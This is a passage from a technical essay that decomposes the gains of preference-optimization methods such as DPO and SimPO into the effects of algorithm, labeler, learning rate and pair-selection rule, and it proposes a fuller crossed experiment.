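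Their warning that win rates can rise while a model gets worse depends much more on the evaluator, because the evidence comes mostly from DeBERTa and Beaver on the harmlessness prompts. With GPT-5 models and random selection, average accuracy never changed by more than half a point, while win rates ranged from 53 to 86%.

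## How to divide the credit between algorithm and labeler

Developers often change the algorithm and the labeler together, and how much of the improvement each gets credit for then depends on which change is counted first. In Meng and colleagues' results, DPO with PairRM's labels has a length-controlled win rate of 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO with ArmoRM's labels has 53.7%, a difference of 13.4 points. Changing the labeler first adds 7.9 points, and then changing the algorithm adds 5.5. In the other order, the algorithm adds 4.4 points and the labeler adds 9.0.

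The usual solution is to average. A factor's *main effect* is the average change from swapping it, taken over all the alternatives for the other factor. The *interaction* is the extent to which the effect of one swap depends on the other factor. In symbols, the score with algorithm $a$ and labeler $l$ is

$$y_{al} = \mu + A_a + L_l + I_{al},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $A_a$ and $L_l$ are the amounts that the algorithm and the labeler add on average, and $I_{al}$ is whatever remains.

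### The sums for DPO and SimPO

| | PairRM | ArmoRM | Effect of the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
| Effect of the algorithm | 4.4 | 5.5 | |

The labeler's main effect is (7.9 + 9.0) / 2 = 8.45 points, and the algorithm's is (4.4 + 5.5) / 2 = 4.95. They add up to the full 13.4 points, so the labeler gets 63% of the credit and the algorithm 37%.

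Statisticians more often divide the variation, which is the sum of the scores' squared distances from their average. The four scores average 46.725. The labeler moves each score up or down by 4.225 points, half its main effect, so it contributes 4 × 4.225² = 71.4. The algorithm likewise contributes 4 × 2.475² = 24.5. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.275 points in each score and contributes 4 × 0.275² = 0.3. Of the total of 96.2, the labeler accounts for 74%, the algorithm for 25% and the interaction for less than 1%.

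The labeler's share rises from 63% to 74% only because squaring the effects gives more weight to the larger one. Both figures are valid, but anyone who quotes one should say whether the effects were squared.

The two main effects are also imprecise. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so does each main effect. Moving the two effects by that much in opposite directions changes the labeler's share of the variation to 55% or 88%, depending on which effect increases. The repeat of this experiment in *AlphaPO* gives main effects of 8.8 points for the labeler and 3.7 for the algorithm, and a labeler share of 84%.

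These sums leave out the largest part of the improvement. The starting model scored 26.0, and training it with the older algorithm (DPO) and the weaker labeler (PairRM) added 14.3 points. That is about half of the 27.7-point gap between the starting model and the best policy.

The division of credit also depends on the metric. In the next table, the interaction is half the difference between SimPO's gain from the new labeler and DPO's gain from it.

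| Metric | Labeler's effect | Algorithm's effect | Interaction | Labeler's share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.45 | 4.95 | 0.55 | 74% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 8.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 95% |
| Arena-Hard | 2.65 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 82% |

On the raw win rate, SimPO leads DPO by 2.6 points with PairRM's labels (40.5 to 37.9), but both score 47.5 with ArmoRM's. The algorithm's main effect of 1.3 points is the average of these two gaps. After training on ArmoRM's labels, DPO's answers were about 13% longer than SimPO's, and correcting for length turns the tie into a 5.5-point lead for SimPO. Much of the credit SimPO gets in the first row is for its shorter answers.

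### Why nine algorithms give the opposite answer

The same calculation for all nine algorithms in the SimPO paper reverses the result. The labeler's main effect is similar, at 7.2 points, but it now accounts for only 23% of the variation, while the algorithm accounts for 74% and the interaction for 3%. The steps are the same as before:

1. The 18 scores average 38.07. The average is 34.49 with PairRM's labels and 41.64 with ArmoRM's, so the labeler moves each score by 3.58 points and contributes 18 × 3.58² ≈ 230.
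2. Each algorithm has an average over the two labelers, from 30.4 for SLiC-HF to 49.2 for SimPO. The squared distances of these nine averages from 38.07 add up to 370.6. Each average stands for two scores, so the algorithm contributes 741.
3. The interaction contributes the remaining 34 of the total of 1,006.

Other selections from the same table give almost any answer:

| Algorithms compared | Labeler | Algorithm | Interaction |
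|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and R-DPO | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| DPO and SimPO | 74% | 25% | under 1% |
| DPO, SimPO, IPO and R-DPO | 68% | 29% | 2% |
| All nine | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| SLiC-HF and SimPO | 15% | 84% | under 1% |

The labeler's effect stays between 7 and 9 points in every row, but its share falls because the algorithms being compared differ more. Saying that "the labeler matters three times as much as the algorithm" is therefore meaningless without listing the algorithms and labelers being compared. The choice of labelers is just as arbitrary, since it consists of one very small reward model and one much larger one. Adding a labeler that picked answers at random would raise the labeler's share, and replacing PairRM with a competent judge would probably lower it.

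A factor's share of the variation also increases with the number of alternatives compared. Two algorithms picked at random from the nine differ by 8.0 points on average, not much more than the 7.2 points between the two labelers, yet the algorithm's share is more than three times the labeler's. Squaring the differences adds to this gap by giving extra weight to the few algorithms that are far from the rest.

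Most of the variation between algorithms comes from whether they learn only from the contrast between two answers. DPO, SimPO, IPO and R-DPO do, and they average 44.8. The four algorithms with a supervised term average 32.5, and KTO averages 33.6. Differences between these three groups account for 88% of the algorithm's contribution. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO, using ArmoRM's labels, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. For someone choosing among algorithms without a supervised term, the third row of the table is more relevant than the fourth.

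### Tuning as a third factor

So far the arithmetic has treated "SimPO with ArmoRM's labels" as a single policy with a single score. But the score also depends on the settings, and the learning rate alone can outweigh both of the other factors. After users complained that the published Llama models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues trained SimPO at three learning rates:

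| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

(The GSM8K scores are higher than those from the earlier comparison because this test gives the model no worked examples and uses a different setup.)

The win rates span 14.9 points, more than the main effects of the labeler and the algorithm combined. A developer who refused to lose more than two points in mathematics would choose the middle learning rate. SimPO would then score 44.6, which is 3.6 points below the published DPO score with the same labels. That is also about the same as the 44.7 that SimPO scored with PairRM's labels at the highest learning rate, so the better labeler would appear to add nothing. Neither comparison would be fair, because the limit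 on mathematics losses would apply to only one of the two policies. The published comparison has a milder form of the same problem, since its settings were chosen without regard to losses on other tasks.

Learning rate mattered much less for Gemma-2-9B-it. SimPO scored 71.7, 72.4 and 71.0 at learning rates of 6, 8 and 10 × 10⁻⁷, and its GSM8K score stayed within about a point of the starting model's. At all three rates it beat DPO, which scored 67.8 with the same ArmoRM labels. The two methods scored about the same on Arena-Hard, with 58.9 for DPO and 58.3 to 59.1 for SimPO. Gemma's learning rates covered a narrower range than Llama's, but that is not enough to explain the difference, because doubling Llama's rate from 5 to 10 × 10⁻⁷ changed its win rate by 9.1 points.

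An algorithm can also score higher because researchers tried more settings for it. In their main experiments, Meng and colleagues searched the same four learning rates for every algorithm, but considered twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. If they tried every combination, they tested 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If all the settings were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of 48 scores would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. That is too little to explain SimPO's lead, but a wider search is also more likely to find settings that really are better.

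Tülu 3 compared algorithms on UltraFeedback and got a very different ranking. Training started from an early version of the Tülu 3 fine-tuned model, and the ranking used the average score over a broad set of benchmarks. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the answer, as SimPO does with its log-probabilities, but unlike SimPO it keeps the frozen copy of the starting model.

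| Algorithm | Runs | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Both SimPO runs ended below the starting model. The best runs of the four algorithms span 4.4 points, while the six runs of length-normalized DPO span 10.5. Raising its $\beta$ from 2 to 15 with everything else fixed improved the score by 8.9 points, and training for one epoch instead of three improved it by 3.9. The five judges in the Tülu 3 test of labelers were only 0.7 points apart. Settings were the largest factor here, but the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is best, because the winner had six runs while SimPO had two and DPO had one.

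SimPO's poor result with Tülu 3 also doesn't contradict its success on AlpacaEval 2. The Tülu 3 developers averaged scores across many skills, most of which have little to do with chat, and used UltraFeedback's existing answers instead of sampling new ones from their model.

Settings can interact with the data as well. When the Tülu 3 developers trained their 70-billion-parameter model, they tried two learning rates on each of two mixtures of preference data:

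| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The first mixture looks better by 1.6 points at the higher rate, and the second looks better by 3.2 at the lower rate. The mixtures differ in much more than their labels, but the same reversal could happen with two labelers. A researcher who tunes the settings on one labeler's data and reuses them for the other's may be measuring how well the settings fit each dataset.

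### Which answers become a pair

The rule that turns scores into pairs is a fourth factor. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Finding the Sweet Spot* while keeping ArmoRM as the labeler and DPO as the algorithm. They sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and selected seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the prompt's mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers can be paired in 21 ways, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one, and each pairing gave a separate training set. Training four starting models on each set produced 84 policies.

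They repeated 11 of the rules for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
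| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4 | |

The scores span 22 points, although the labeler, algorithm, prompts and sampled answers are the same. Some of the rules for choosing pairs are poor ones that few developers would use, such as pairing two excellent answers. But pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is standard practice, and replacing only the rejected answer in those pairs raised the win rate from 42.0 to 49.1. This 7.1-point gain is close to what DPO gained from replacing PairRM with ArmoRM.

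In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, training clearly suffered when the rejected answer was the lowest-scoring of 400 or too close to the chosen one. They conclude that the rejected answer should be two standard deviations below the mean, but their results don't support such a specific recommendation. With the highest-scoring answer as chosen, the three options for the rejected answer from the mean down to two standard deviations below it gave scores within 0.9 points of each other, which is less than the noise.

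They attribute the first problem to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which grows with the number of samples $n$ until the loss saturates and the policy has little left to learn. The gap is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. A wider score gap can't be the direct cause, because the plain DPO loss doesn't use the reward model's scores. More likely, the worst of 400 answers is often an obvious failure, such as broken or irrelevant text, which the policy quickly learns to tell apart from a good answer. That would fit their observation that these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy.

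The number of samples matters even under the standard rule. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of two answers gave a win rate of 31.9, and training it on the best and worst of five gave 45.2. This gain of 13.4 points is larger than the gain from any labeler swap described so far. The gain was 9.0 points for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, but only 0.9 for the Mistral model that had received just supervised fine-tuning.

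Xiao and colleagues also trained SimPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 400 answers. It scored 44.6, which is 2.6 points more than DPO on the same kind of pairs but 4.5 points less than DPO with the better rule. They didn't train SimPO with the better rule, so how the algorithm and the rule interact is unknown. They also tried a second labeler, a Skywork reward model, with their final recipe, which takes the best of many answers as chosen and the worst of five as rejected. More samples again improved the policy up to a point. This suggests the recipe isn't specific to ArmoRM, but they didn't repeat the full comparison of rules with Skywork's scores.

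### Controlled comparisons of algorithms

Recent studies have compared algorithms more carefully than the papers that introduced them did. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each of eight algorithms separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and usually several learning rates. They divide the algorithms into two types. *Pairwise* algorithms (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the policy's scores for the two answers. *Pointwise* algorithms (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) separately push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, regardless of the gap between them.

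| Policy and test | After supervised fine-tuning | Four pairwise algorithms | Four pointwise algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries, win rate | 35.6 | 90.2 to 91.6 | 87.2 to 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 2.6 | 19.0 to 21.5 | 13.5 to 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | 22.2 | 28.9 to 30.2 | 28.4 to 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, six mathematics tests | 24.0 | 31.5 to 32.8 | 30.8 to 31.0 |

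In the second and fourth rows, every pairwise algorithm beat every pointwise one, as also happened with Mistral 7B on chat benchmarks. In the other two rows, the two groups' ranges overlap. Eight algorithms can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability that all four pairwise algorithms would rank above the pointwise ones by chance is 1 in 70.

The ranking within the pairwise group varied across models and benchmarks. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, but the lowest mathematics average of the four methods for both Qwen models. DPO had the highest mathematics average for both Qwen models, though its lead over ORPO at 14 billion parameters was negligible.

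Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise algorithms waste some of the model's capacity. If all the answers to a prompt have high scores, a pointwise loss pushes down the rejected answer's score even when the order is already right, while a pairwise loss doesn't change when both scores rise or fall together. In a simulation with tiny networks, the two types of loss did equally well on data without this prompt-level bias. When the bias was present, pairwise losses were more accurate for networks of intermediate size, but there was little difference for very small or larger ones. This would explain why the gap appears only for some combinations of model and task.

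Part of the algorithm effect in the nine-algorithm sums comes from ORPO's supervised term, which researchers can remove. ORPO was among the weaker algorithms in the SimPO paper, where it included that term. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 13.4% from ORPO with the term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, took the opposite approach to fairness by giving the algorithms the same settings. The study trained Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs made from GSM8K's training problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, it compared DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds for each. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

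The experiment found no winner partly because its statistical power was low. ORPO scored 4.1 points more than DPO and still missed the corrected threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed gains of a few points. SimPO's result also depends on its settings. Li lists a $\beta$ of 0.1, and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO. If SimPO used that $\beta$, the target margin between the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probability per token was 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which means the chosen answer's tokens had to be about 150 times as probable on average. With the settings that Meng and colleagues first used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the target was 0.56, or less than twice as probable.

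The ranking also changed with the size of the model:

| Algorithm | GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last to first, partly because of format. The strict version of the test marks a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format, and SimPO's 7-billion-parameter policy was unusually consistent about format. The 7-billion-parameter models were also trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, instead of with full training. Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion parameters but couldn't check at 7 billion.

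How much the algorithm mattered depended heavily on the test. The scores of five training methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems, and 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning.

Neither study shows how much of the credit belongs to the labeler. Li used one source of preference pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used several datasets that differed in prompts and answers as well as labels. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer because it varies the training objective, the number of answers per prompt, whether the policy keeps producing new answers, and the quality of the reward model. But its comparison of objectives on fixed data uses pairs labeled by a single reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, and the training aims for high scores from that same model. The experiments that crossed algorithms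 with labelers, in the SimPO, *AlphaPO* and RS-DPO papers, each used only two reward models.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

A better experiment would have every labeler rank the same sampled answers, say five per prompt, and use one rule to pick the training pairs from each ranking. Researchers would then train a policy with every combination of algorithm and labeler, or 16 policies with four of each. Reasonable algorithms would be DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO without its supervised term, and the labelers could be PairRM, ArmoRM, a recent Skywork model and a prompted judge.

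Each combination of algorithm and labeler would need its own search for settings, with the same number of attempts and a range wide enough that the best value doesn't fall at the edge. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best for Llama 3.1 8B with a $\beta$ of 0.003. The SimPO paper's search went no lower than 0.01, so existing ranges may be too narrow. Researchers should choose settings using different prompts from those in the final test. They should also decide in advance how much loss in mathematics or general knowledge they will accept, because otherwise the search will select the settings that give up the most knowledge for higher chat scores.

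After the search, each combination would need several training runs with different seeds. It would help to check that changing the seed changes the run, because Li found that a fault in how the training software passed on the seed had made supposedly different runs identical. With 12 settings tried and three final runs for each combination, the experiment would take 240 runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours on eight A100 processors for each run, so the total would be 240 to 480 processor-days, compared with about 651 for their own study.

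Three seeds per combination of algorithm and labeler would be enough to measure the main effects but not small interactions. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference between two labelers, averaged over four algorithms, would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference between two algorithms' gains from switching labelers would have a standard error of 1.6 points. SimPO gained 1.1 points more than DPO from ArmoRM's labels, and confirming a difference that small would take about 26 seeds per combination.

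The evaluator should have no connection with any of the labelers. If it shares one labeler's preferences, the extra points inflate that labeler's main effect, and careful tuning will not remove them. Blind votes by people, tests with answer keys, and a judge from a model family that supplied none of the labels would all help. The results should include scores for the starting model and every combination of algorithm and labeler, so that readers can work out the shares of credit for the alternatives they are choosing between.

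The experiment would need to be repeated with a second model from another family, since both the best labeler and the ranking of algorithms can change with the model. That would double the number of training runs. PPO and other online algorithms would need a separate comparison, because they produce new answers throughout training. In that comparison, researchers can hold the prompts and the number of scored answers constant, but each labeler will lead the policy to write different answers, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from the effect of the answers.
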